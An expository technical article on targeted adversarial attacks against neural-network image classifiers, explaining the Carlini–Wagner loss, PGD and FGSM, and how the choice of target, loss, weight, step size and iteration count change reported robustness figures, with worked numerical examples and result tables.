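# Targeted adversarial attacks on neural network classifiers and how attack settings change measured robustness

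## Targeted attacks and what a robustness figure measures

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. A small, carefully chosen change to the input can make the classifier pick a wrong class, even if a person wouldn't notice the change. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example and the search for it an adversarial attack. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the target, a wrong class the attacker chose beforehand. A malware author, for instance, wants a scanner to label the malware harmless and gains nothing if it labels harmless software as malware.

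Researchers also use attacks to measure how robust a classifier is. If an attack has to change an image a great deal before the classifier errs, the classifier counts as robust on that image. Papers that propose defences report the average size of the change needed, or the share of images on which the attack failed when changes were limited to a certain size. These figures depend on the network, but also on how the researcher posed the problem and how well the attack searched for a successful change.

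### The classifier and the size of a change

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the notation that much later work follows. An image x is a list of n pixel values, each between 0 and 1. The network computes one score per class, the logit Z_i(x), and the classifier outputs the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

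F_i(x) = exp(Z_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(Z_j(x))

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and −2 into probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. It keeps the order of the classes, so the most probable class also has the largest logit. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is −log F_y(x), where F_y(x) is the probability the network gives the correct class y, so the loss is small when that probability is high. An attacker can raise this loss for the correct class or lower it for the target class.

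The perturbation δ is the change added to the input, and its size depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ0 norm counts the entries that changed, ℓ1 adds up their absolute changes, ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, and ℓ∞ is the largest absolute change. Altering 100 pixels by 0.1 each gives a perturbation of size 100 in ℓ0, 10 in ℓ1, 1 in ℓ2 and 0.1 in ℓ∞. None of these norms matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede.

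Most of this work assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the architecture and every parameter and can therefore compute gradients. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend this assumption in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* with a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A classifier that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one who knows less.

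### The targeted and the untargeted problem

For a target t, the targeted problem is

minimise ‖δ‖_p subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where C(x) is the class the classifier outputs. The second constraint keeps the result a valid image. It rules out some perturbations that would otherwise work, so it can lengthen the shortest distance and never shorten it. The untargeted problem is the same except that the first constraint becomes C(x + δ) ≠ y.

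Write d_t(x) for the smallest targeted distance and d(x) for the smallest untargeted one. Any perturbation that solves the untargeted problem makes the classifier output some particular wrong class, and so it also solves the targeted problem for that class. Conversely, every targeted success is an untargeted success. Hence

d(x) = min over t ≠ y of d_t(x)

Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient, and often less accurate, way of attacking every target class and keeping the result closest to the original image. Attacking every target takes nine runs per image with ten classes and 999 with the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, where they sampled 100 targets instead.

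### An example with three classes

An example classifier has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can be any real numbers. Its logits are A = x₁, B = x₂ and C = −x₁. At the input (2, 1) they are 2, 1 and −2, so the classifier outputs A, the correct class. In this example, a tie counts as a success for the attacker.

To reach B, the input has to satisfy x₂ ≥ x₁. The nearest such point is (1.5, 1.5), at an ℓ2 distance of √0.5, or about 0.707.

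For the classifier to output C, C's logit must at least match both A's and B's. It matches A's once x₁ falls to 0, and the nearest point with x₁ = 0 is (0, 1), at distance 2. The logits there are 0, 1 and 0, so the classifier outputs B. Matching B's logit requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and the nearest point that meets this condition alone is at distance 3/√2, or about 2.121. The nearest point that meets both conditions is the origin, at distance √5, or about 2.236. A targeted attack that only pushes the target's logit above the original class's can therefore stop too early, while a third class still has the highest logit.

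The untargeted distance is the smaller of the two, 0.707. Averaging over both targets gives 1.47, and always targeting the least likely class gives 2.236. All three figures describe the same classifier at the same input. The distances also depend on the norm. In ℓ∞ the distances to B and C are 0.5 and 2, and in ℓ1 they are 1 and 3.

### How the choice of target moves the average

Real networks show the same spread. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked each test image with three different target classes: the runner-up (the most probable wrong class), a random wrong class and the least probable class. The figures below are the average ℓ2 distances found by Carlini and Wagner's attack. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

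| Network | Runner-up | Random | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.504 | 2.005 | 2.377 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.188 | 0.372 | 0.836 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.212 | 0.647 | 0.767 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.190 | 0.603 | 0.837 |

On the CIFAR-10 network, the least likely target is more than four times as far away as the runner-up. On the digit network, it is only about 1.6 times as far, so there is no fixed conversion between the two kinds of figure. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) reports a ratio of about three for another CIFAR network, 0.310 to 0.101.

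On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner attacked all nine wrong classes and reported average ℓ2 distances of 0.17 for the easiest class, 0.33 for a random class and 0.51 for the hardest. Only the easiest-class figure estimates the untargeted distance. The runner-up, the class with the second-highest logit, is a convenient substitute for the easiest class. It is usually the easiest target, but not always, because distance depends on how fast the gap between the two logits closes as well as on how wide the gap is.

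Images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack also affect the average, because their untargeted distance is 0. A classifier with 80% accuracy gets a fifth of images wrong. Weng and colleagues excluded such images. Two papers can therefore report different averages for the same network and attack code, depending on whether they include these images.

### Robust accuracy and the robustness curve

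Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right after an attack of size at most ε. Plotted against ε, it gives the robustness curve, which starts at ordinary accuracy and falls as ε grows. If d(x) is the smallest untargeted distance for each of N inputs, and 0 for inputs the classifier already gets wrong, then

ρ(ε) = (number of inputs with d(x) > ε) / N

Researchers estimate this curve in two ways. A fixed-budget attack looks for a successful perturbation within a given ε, so each run gives one point on the curve. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest successful perturbation of each input, and the resulting distances give the whole curve at once. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, call these attacks bounded and unbounded, and object to the habit of testing defences at a single ε, often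 the one used in training.

In a made-up example, one classifier has distances of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0 on three images, and another has 0.5 on all three. At ε = 0.4, the first gets two images right and the second gets all three. At ε = 0.6, the first still gets two right, but the second gets none. The first has the higher average distance, 0.7 against 0.5, but the average does not show its weakness on one image. The rankings of real defences also change with ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, re-ranked published models at values of ε other than the one used by RobustBench, a public leaderboard. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 17 defences moved by five places or more.

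Targeted attack results need to be recorded separately from untargeted ones. In the three-class example, no perturbation within an ℓ2 budget of 2.1 makes the classifier output C, so a targeted attack on C fails. But the classifier is wrong at (0, 1), which is well within that budget. A failed targeted attack is therefore weak evidence about robust accuracy, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines separate success rates for targeted and untargeted attacks. Scionis and colleagues instead use targeted runs to steer the search, and accept any misclassification found along the way.

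### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

A successful attack returns a perturbation that one run of the classifier can verify. The size of that perturbation is an upper bound on the size of the smallest one that would succeed. A failed attack does not prove that no successful perturbation exists, because a better search might have found one. The measured robustness curve therefore lies on or above the true one.

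Suppose an attack on the three-class example stops after a poor search and reports a distance of 1.5 for class B, where the true distance is 0.707. A more robust classifier with a true distance of 1.5, tested with a perfect attack, would give the same result. Scionis and colleagues criticise the standard benchmark for this reason, since high robust accuracy may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and readers cannot tell which from the figure alone. One cause of the second case is gradient masking, where adversarial inputs exist but the model's gradients do not help an attack find them.

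Two competent attacks can give very different distances for the same network. In tests by Weng and colleagues, using the runner-up target on a CIFAR-10 network, the Carlini–Wagner attack gave an average ℓ2 distance of 0.188, while an iterative attack that steps along the sign of the gradient gave 0.552. In ℓ∞ the order reverses, with 0.022 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.013 for the sign attack. Under each norm, both attacks estimate the same property of the network, and the smaller distance is closer to the true value. Since every success is valid evidence, a researcher can run both attacks and keep the smaller distance for each image.

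An attack setting can also hide a real difference between targets. On MobileNet, the sign attack gave an ℓ∞ distortion of 0.010 for the runner-up, random and least likely targets, while Carlini–Wagner gave 0.006, 0.018 and 0.025. Weng and colleagues limited the sign attack's budget to eight values, the smallest of which was 0.01, so the uniform 0.010 probably reflects that list more than the network.

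### Lower bounds and exact distances

A certified lower bound is a distance within which an input provably has no adversarial example. Weng and colleagues derive one from the gap between two logits. If the gap between the original class and class j is g, and it can shrink by at most L per unit of distance, then closing it takes a distance of at least g/L. In the three-class example, the A–B gap is 1 and its gradient has length √2, so the bound is 0.707, which is also the exact distance. The A–C gap is 4 and its gradient has length 2, so the bound on the distance to C is 2. This is less than the true distance of 2.236 because the bound ignores B.

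For a deep network, L is the largest gradient length anywhere in a region around the input, and it is hard to compute. Weng and colleagues estimate it from random samples and call their score CLEVER. The score does not depend on any attack, but it is not a certificate, because the samples can miss the point where the gradient is largest. For 25% of the images they tested on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the ℓ2 score for the least likely target was greater than the length of a perturbation that succeeded.

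Randomized smoothing gives a bound that scales to large networks. Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, describe the version due to Cohen and co-authors. It replaces the classifier with a smoothed one, which outputs the class that the original gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ disturbs the input. If the top class has probability at least p_A under that noise and the runner-up at most p_B, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

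(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

changes the smoothed classifier's output, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier and leaves the original without one. Any such proof also covers only the inputs tested, a limit that Carlini and colleagues stress in their 2019 guidelines.

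On very small networks, researchers can compute the smallest adversarial distance and measure how much an attack overshoots it. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* for a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units. They used Reluplex, a program that either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or produces one. Starting from the Carlini–Wagner result, they used binary search to look for the minimum distance to within 0.001, for ten images and all nine targets each. In ℓ∞, the search finished in 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038, with a mean improvement of 11.6% per case. The cases that finished may not be typical of the rest. The problem is also NP-complete, so this check was impractical for networks of ordinary size.

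They repeated the test on a copy of the network trained on adversarial examples. Over the 35 cases that finished for both networks, the true distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, and the attack's estimate rose from 0.042 to 0.18. The attack overestimated the distance by a similar proportion on both networks, so the ratio between its estimates was nearly right. This may not hold for a defence that interferes with the attack's search.

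Even on this tiny network, many of the distances the attack found were much too large, with the true minimum 30% or 40% lower. When the attack did badly for one target on an image, it tended to do badly for other targets on the same image. Carlini and colleagues traced the worst cases to gradient descent, which at first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled in a worse local minimum. A small initial step in the right direction fixed the problem, but random initial steps did not help much.

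## Turning the smallest-perturbation problem into a loss

Gradient descent, the search method that went wrong on those small networks, needs a number that changes gradually with the input. The condition C(x + δ) = t doesn't provide one, because the output class stays the same over a whole region of inputs and then switches at a boundary. In the three-class example, the label is A at (2, 1) and at every point close by, so its derivative there is zero and doesn't indicate that B lies up and to the left. An attack therefore replaces the condition with a loss, a continuous function that falls as the input approaches class t. The choice of loss and its weight relative to the size of the perturbation both affect the reported distance.

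### The penalty form of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the targeted problem in ℓ2 and approximated it by

minimise c·|δ| + loss(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The loss is the network's training loss, usually cross-entropy, computed as if t were the correct class. They solved this with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients, using a version that keeps every pixel within its range. They repeated the search for different values of c. In this formula c multiplies the size of the perturbation, so the smallest perturbation comes from the largest c whose solution still reaches the target, although they describe looking for the smallest such c.

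This method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex. A neural network's loss is not convex, so Szegedy and colleagues treat the result as an approximation. They still found a close adversarial example for every image they tried. On a digit network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the average distortion was 0.058 per pixel (root mean square), or an ℓ2 length of about 1.6.

### The Carlini–Wagner loss

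Carlini and Wagner put the weight on the loss instead. Their ℓ2 attack, which researchers later ran on sparse coding networks too, minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

The inner difference is the logit margin, which is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. With κ = 0, f falls to zero when these two logits are equal and stays at zero as the target's logit rises further, so only the size of the perturbation is left to reduce.

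Comparing the target with every other class avoids the problem that class C posed in the example. Starting from (2, 1), descent on f alone first lowers x₁, because A has the highest logit. Once x₁ drops below x₂, B has the highest logit, and the direction turns diagonally towards the origin, the true nearest point. If the loss compared C only with A, descent would keep moving left as far as (−1, 1) before C tied with B, at a distance of 3 instead of 2.236.

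The parameter κ, called the confidence, sets how far the target must lead. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the paper for a library of attacks and defences, adds κ to the margin and replaces negative results with zero. This is the same function shifted by κ, so its gradients are the same. In the A-to-B example, B needs a lead of κ and the shortest distance becomes (1 + κ)/√2, so κ = 1 doubles it to 1.414. Measuring the smallest distance therefore requires κ = 0, which Carlini and Wagner used. They raised κ to produce adversarial examples that also fool a second network. Between two digit classifiers, each trained on half the data, the transfer success rate rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at about κ = 20.

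### What the weight c does

For the step from A to B, the loss with κ = 0 is

‖δ‖² + c·max(m − g·δ, 0)

Here m = 1 is the gap between the two logits and g = (−1, 1) is the direction that closes it fastest, with ‖g‖² = 2. The best δ lies along g, so δ = s·g for some scalar s, and the loss becomes 2s² + c·max(1 − 2s, 0). While the gap is open, the derivative is 4s − 2c, which is zero at s = c/2. If c is below 1, this is the minimiser, a gap of 1 − c remains, and the attack fails. If c is 1 or more, the minimiser is s = 1/2, where the gap closes and the distance is 0.707. Raising c further does not change the exact solution. In general, the threshold is c = 2m/‖g‖².

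An optimiser, however, approaches the exact solution in steps and can overshoot it. Plain gradient descent starts at δ = 0, where the gradient is −c·g, so its first step has length α·c·‖g‖. With c = 100 and α = 0.01, this is 1.414, twice the distance needed. The gap is now closed, so the remaining gradient only shrinks δ, by 2% per step. After 34 of these steps, the distance is down to 0.712. Two steps later, the input has crossed back over the boundary and the penalty has pushed it out again, to a distance of 2.10.

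The table gives the results of the same calculation for other weights and step sizes.

| c | Step size α | First success | Distance at first success | Smallest distance in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | never | – | – |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | step 119 | 0.708 | no success |
| 2 | 0.01 | step 35 | 0.717 | 0.715 |
| 100 | 0.01 | step 1 | 1.414 | 0.712 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | step 51 | 0.718 | 0.711 |

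A weight of c = 1.1 is large enough in theory, but the attack fails if it stops after 100 steps. With only ten steps at this step size, c must be at least 5.5. The smallest weight that works therefore depends on the number of steps and the step size as well as on the network. The stopping rule also affects the result. With c = 100 and α = 0.01, an attack that stops at its first success returns 1.414, while one that continues and keeps its best result returns 0.712.

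In this example the overshoot does little lasting harm, because the first step goes in the right direction and later steps can shorten the perturbation. On a real network, the direction that reduces f changes from place to place. Carlini and Wagner observed that when c is large, the first steps reduce f in the easiest direction and ignore the distance, which leads the search to a worse solution. On MNIST they tried values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded, but the adversarial examples were farther from the original images.

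### Searching for c, and the optimiser's settings

Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that succeeds, using a binary search that lowers c after a success and raises it after a failure. The smallest successful c is not always the best, but it gave a distance within 5% of that from the best c they tried in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

Each value of c requires a full run of the optimiser. In their comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 iterations each, or 200,000 updates for one image and one target. They used the Adam optimiser, which keeps a running average of the gradient for each pixel and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found solutions of the same quality, but Adam was much faster, and 92% of the time it came within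 95% of the optimum in 1,000 iterations.

Adam's division also changes how c and the step size interact. Adam's first step moves each coordinate by about α whatever the value of c, so in the example α = 0.01 gives a first step of length 0.014 even with c = 100. With a large c, however, Adam shrinks the perturbation slowly once the gap has closed, because it is still dividing by the size of the earlier, much larger gradients.

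The 2016 paper does not give Adam's step size. Carlini (2016) set it to 0.01 in *l0_attack.py*, the code for the ℓ0 version of the attack, with a comment that larger values converge faster but to less accurate results. The same file sets 1,000 iterations and an initial c of 0.001, and by default stops each descent at the first valid solution. Another implementation, Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *carlini wagner*, defaults to five rounds of 1,000 iterations, a step size of 0.005 and an initial c of 0.01. Its 5,000 updates are a fortieth of the number in the 2016 comparison, although both attacks are called Carlini–Wagner.

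How the search raises c can determine whether it succeeds. A search that starts at 0.01 and doubles c after every failure reaches only 0.16 in five rounds, so on the A-to-B example it reports that no adversarial example exists. A search that starts at the same value but multiplies c by ten reaches 1 in the third round. Such failures, and the computation the search requires, are reasons to use solvers without a penalty weight, like the one in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019).

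### Keeping pixels in range

The optimiser also has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping the image after each step upsets optimisers with momentum, because the next step starts from a point that the momentum does not reflect. Clipping inside the loss creates flat spots. If a pixel's variable has drifted to 1.3, the network receives 1, small changes to the variable make no difference, and the gradient is zero. Carlini and Wagner instead optimise a new variable w, with

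x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1)

Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid image, but the same step in w changes some pixels more than others. A pixel of value p changes at the rate 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for mid-grey and about 0.02 for a nearly black pixel at 0.01. With random targets on MNIST, the logit margin gave an average distance of 3.47 with this change of variables, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss. The change of variables thus did no better than clipping after each step, which is the simplest method.

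A stored image has only 256 levels per pixel, so the attack rounds its result at the end. Rounding can make an adversarial image fail if it is only just across the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner repaired such images by changing one pixel value at a time, which never failed in their tests.

Other norms need a different distance term. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient is zero for a second pixel that has changed almost as much, and descent swings back and forth between the two. Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ, which starts at 1 and falls by 10% after each round that keeps all changes below it. For ℓ0, they run the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributes least, until the attack fails. The remaining set of pixels is minimal, but a different set might be smaller.

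### Probabilities or logits

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit margin after comparing seven losses on 1,000 MNIST cases. The table below shows the results for random targets and the tanh variable. "Rival" means the highest value among the other classes, and softplus(u) = log(1 + eᵘ) is a smooth version of max(u, 0).

| Loss f | Average ℓ2 distance | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target, shifted by 1 | 4.35 | 100% |
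| max(rival F − F_t, 0) | 3.22 | 44% |
| softplus(rival F − F_t) − log 2 | 3.47 | 44% |
| max(0.5 − F_t, 0) | 4.03 | 55% |
| −log(2F_t), printed as −log(2F_t − 2) | 3.58 | 100% |
| max(rival Z − Z_t, 0) | 3.47 | 100% |
| softplus(rival Z − Z_t) − log 2 | 3.53 | 100% |

The loss with the lowest average perturbation size, 3.22, failed in more than half the cases. The averages include only successful attacks, so this one leaves out the failed cases, which are probably harder. Among the losses that always succeeded, the logit margin has the lowest average.

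Losses built on probabilities work badly because no single weight c suits the whole path from the original image to the adversarial example. Near the original image, the target's probability F_t and its gradient are almost zero, so the attack cannot start moving unless c is larger than one over that gradient. For the loss max(0.5 − F_t, 0), the average c that worked was about a million. Closer to the boundary, the gradient grows roughly exponentially, and the same c makes the loss far outweigh the distance term. Logits change almost linearly along the path, so a loss built on them can use one c throughout.

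Carlini and Wagner give the same explanation for cross-entropy, which they call the worst of the seven. Their own figures make that doubtful. Cross-entropy succeeded every time, with an average distance 25% above the best. Taking the logarithm also divides the gradient by F_t, so the gradient of −log F_t is not small when F_t is small. The fifth loss in the table, as printed, takes the logarithm of a negative number. The natural correction, −log(2F_t), differs from cross-entropy only by a constant and should have the same gradient, yet the fifth loss did nearly as well as the logit margin. The printed formula for cross-entropy also has the wrong sign. The comparison is good evidence against losses built on raw probabilities, but weak evidence against cross-entropy.

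### Saturation and rounding

When a network is confident in the correct class, cross-entropy is a weaker loss for untargeted attacks than for targeted ones. The derivative of −log F_y with respect to the logit Z_i is F_i − 1 if i = y and F_i otherwise. An untargeted attack raises this loss for the correct class y. If the network is nearly certain of that class, F_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every component of the gradient is tiny, an effect called saturation. A targeted attack lowers −log F_t for the target class t, and the gradient of this loss is large while F_t is small and fades only after the attack succeeds.

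Multiplying every logit in the three-class example by 50 makes the classifier far more certain without moving any boundary, so the distance to B is still 0.707. At (2, 1), the probability of B is now about 2 × 10⁻²², but a 32-bit number cannot differ from 1 by less than about 6 × 10⁻⁸. F_A therefore rounds to exactly 1, and the component F_A − 1 becomes 0 while the component for B does not. As a result, the computed gradient points straight up instead of diagonally along (−1, 1). An untargeted attack that follows it in small steps of fixed length moves straight up until the logit gap has fallen from 50 to about 16.6. It then turns diagonally and crosses the boundary at a distance of about 0.85, a fifth farther than necessary.

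When the logit gap is larger still, the exponentials themselves round to zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit at a gap of 16.6 for 16-bit numbers, 103.3 for 32-bit and 744.4 for 64-bit. Targeted attacks can also fail if the software computes F_t before taking its logarithm, because F_t may already have rounded to zero. Carlini and Wagner found that defensive distillation, a training method that inflates logits, had stopped earlier attacks largely through such rounding.

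The logit margin involves no exponentials, so it does not saturate, but its gradient grows with the logits. Scaling the logits in the example by 50 lowers the threshold for c from 1 to 0.02, so a search for c has to cover that range.

Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, published in 2020, removes the dependence on scale. With the logits sorted as z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ z₃ and so on, an untargeted attack maximises

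DLR = −(Z_y − max over i ≠ y of Z_i) / (z₁ − z₃)

Multiplying all logits by the same number changes the numerator and denominator equally. At (2, 1) in the example, the loss is −1/4 both before and after scaling. The targeted form is

DLR_t = −(Z_y − Z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

The targeted difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss needs at least four classes. Its numerator includes only the logits of the correct class and the target class. This is a drawback when the attack must reach one particular class, but not when any misclassification counts.

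### The 2025 analysis of floating-point error

Yu and colleagues keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits before the softmax. MIFPE, an earlier loss by two of them, divides the logits by the gap between the top two, so the top two scaled logits always differ by 1. It treats the divisor as a constant when computing gradients. The new loss, T-MIFPE, makes these logits differ by t* instead and recomputes t* at every iteration to minimise a worst-case bound on the gradient's relative error.

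For an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, minimising this bound means maximising the most important coefficient in the gradient. With two classes, that coefficient is proportional to t/(1 + eᵗ), which peaks at 0.278 when t ≈ 1.28. At t = 1, the MIFPE setting, it is 0.269, so changing t would gain little in this case.

For a targeted attack that has not yet succeeded, the coefficient keeps growing with t, and only rounding to zero sets a limit. Yu and colleagues choose

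t* = max{ 1, λ·(z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − Z_t) }

where λ is the limit for the number format, such as 103.3 for 32-bit. For target C in the unscaled example, t* is about 25.8. At that scale, the leading class takes almost all the probability and cross-entropy is very nearly a multiple of the logit margin. The theory thus leads most of the way back to Carlini and Wagner's loss.

The experiments used one random seed and covered only untargeted attacks, so the targeted formula is untested. All the losses were run with projected gradient descent (PGD), a fixed-budget attack that steps along the sign of the gradient and moves the result back within ε if needed. Each run used 100 iterations, momentum and a decaying step size. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for four of the models, where lower figures mean a stronger attack. The last column gives the published result of AutoAttack, a standard ensemble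 of attacks that uses at least 4,900 iterations. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 models and 0.3 for the MNIST model.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, "Uncovering limits", WRN-70-16 | 67.96 | 66.70 | 66.78 | 65.96 | 65.95 | 65.87 |
| CIFAR-10, neural level sets | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
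| CIFAR-10, MMA training | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.24 | 47.05 | 39.76 |
| MNIST, fast adversarial training | 86.82 | 86.96 | 87.42 | 86.60 | 86.59 | 82.93 |

On the level-set model, changing only the loss lowered measured robust accuracy from 79% to 40%. The model's accuracy without any attack was 81.3%, so the cross-entropy attack had found almost no adversarial examples. On the other CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞, T-MIFPE gave robust accuracies 0.6 to 3.2 points lower than cross-entropy did. The logit margin and DLR losses were usually more effective than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, but less effective on all five MNIST models.

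The difference between MIFPE and T-MIFPE is much smaller, at most 0.19 points on any CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞, and it might not recur with other seeds, since only one was used. In Yu and colleagues' results, GAMA-PGD, another 100-iteration attack, is ahead on two of three CIFAR-100 models and on both ImageNet models, although they claim consistent gains over it.

It is also uncertain whether rounding is the main reason cross-entropy does worse. Rescaling the logits reduces rounding error, but it also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient, which changes the direction of the step even in exact arithmetic. The experiments varied the loss but not the number format, so running the cross-entropy attack again in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two explanations. The error bound also assumes a rounding error of fixed size, which suits a subtraction such as F_y − 1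 but overstates the error in multiplying small numbers. On the MMA model, even the best of these losses left robust accuracy more than seven points above AutoAttack's figure, so most of the overestimate there has some cause other than the choice among them.

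## What step size and iteration count do to a fixed-step attack

After choosing a loss, a researcher must set the step size α, which is how far one iteration moves the input, and the iteration count K. The simplest attacks keep α fixed. Part of the error in their results comes from α and K alone, and for a linear classifier we can calculate all of it with simple arithmetic.

### The attack, line by line

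The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and co-authors published in 2014, changes every pixel by ε in a single step, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with many small ones. They also gave a targeted version, whose target t is the class the network considers least likely. With J(x, t) as the cross-entropy for the target, it works like this:

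1. Start at the original image: x₀ = x.
2. Compute the gradient of J(x_k, t) with respect to each pixel and keep only its sign.
3. Move each pixel by α against that sign: x′ = x_k − α·sign(∇J(x_k, t)).
4. Clip each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. The result is x_{k+1}.
5. Return to line 2 until the attack has taken K steps.

The minus sign lowers the loss for the target. An untargeted attack uses the correct class y and a plus sign instead. If a programmer changes the label to t but keeps the plus sign, the attack moves the input away from the target and the network looks robust. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that the targeted version caused misclassification in more than 99% of cases, though not necessarily as the target class.

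In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) run the same kind of update from a random point within ε of the image. This method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Yu and colleagues used to compare losses. Under ℓ∞, the clipping in line 4 is the projection back into the allowed region. Under ℓ2, an attack usually divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. Mądry and colleagues use sign steps because they make the step size easier to choose. The length of a step along the raw gradient would depend on the scale of the logits.

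### Reach

Line 3 moves a pixel by at most α. Clipping can't make that move longer, because the pixel was already within its range before the step. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) proves the same for ℓ2 steps and any closed convex region. An attack that starts at the original image therefore moves each pixel by at most αK in K steps. If αK is less than the targeted ℓ∞ distance d_t(x), the attack fails regardless of the gradients.

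In a simple example, a linear classifier sorts 100-pixel images into two classes. For one image, the original class's logit is 2.32 higher than the target's, and each pixel closes the gap by 1 per unit of change in the right direction. Moving every pixel by 0.0232 closes the gap exactly, and no smaller ℓ∞ perturbation can, because the ℓ∞ distance for a linear classifier is the gap divided by the sum of the absolute gradient entries. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) derives this formula for general norms. An attack limited to 20 iterations with a step size of 0.001 moves each pixel by at most 0.020, so it fails, and the researcher wrongly counts the input as robust at ε = 0.03.

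The same paper reports that, in practice, the attack never reached the edge of the allowed region with some standard step sizes, so its effective budget was well below ε. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that PGD with α = 0.01 was weaker than a single FGSM step on cybersecurity data, grew stronger as α rose, and overtook FGSM at α = 0.05 or more. The paper describes this as specific to normalised tabular data, but it could happen on any input when the steps are too small and too few to cover the allowed region. Ten steps of 0.01 move a feature by at most 0.1, while FGSM moves it by the full ε.

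An attack with enough reach can still fail, because it may not move every pixel in a useful direction from the start. In the three-class example, the ℓ∞ distance from (2, 1) to class C is 2. Suppose an attack uses the logit margin as its loss and takes steps of 0.4. The first three steps lower only x₁, because A has the highest logit. The next two lower both inputs and end at (0, 0.2), where the classifier still outputs B. These five steps add up to 2, but x₂ has moved by only 0.8, and reaching class C requires 1. A sixth step succeeds, even with clipping at ε = 2. With cross-entropy as its loss, the attack would have succeeded in five steps. It would have lowered both inputs from the first step, because the sign function turns even a small gradient into a full step.

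### Resolution

An attack that stops at its first success can overshoot the boundary by up to one step. The linear example gives these results:

| Step size α | Steps to first success | Distance found | Excess in distance | Excess in mean squared distance | Limit of 20 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.030 | 29% | 67% | succeeds |
| 0.005 | 5 | 0.025 | 8% | 16% | succeeds |
| 0.001 | 24 | 0.024 | 3% | 7% | fails |

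The mean squared distance is the average of the squared pixel changes. *Foolbox*, a library of attacks (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), includes it as one of its standard measures. Squaring roughly doubles a small percentage error and more than doubles a large one.

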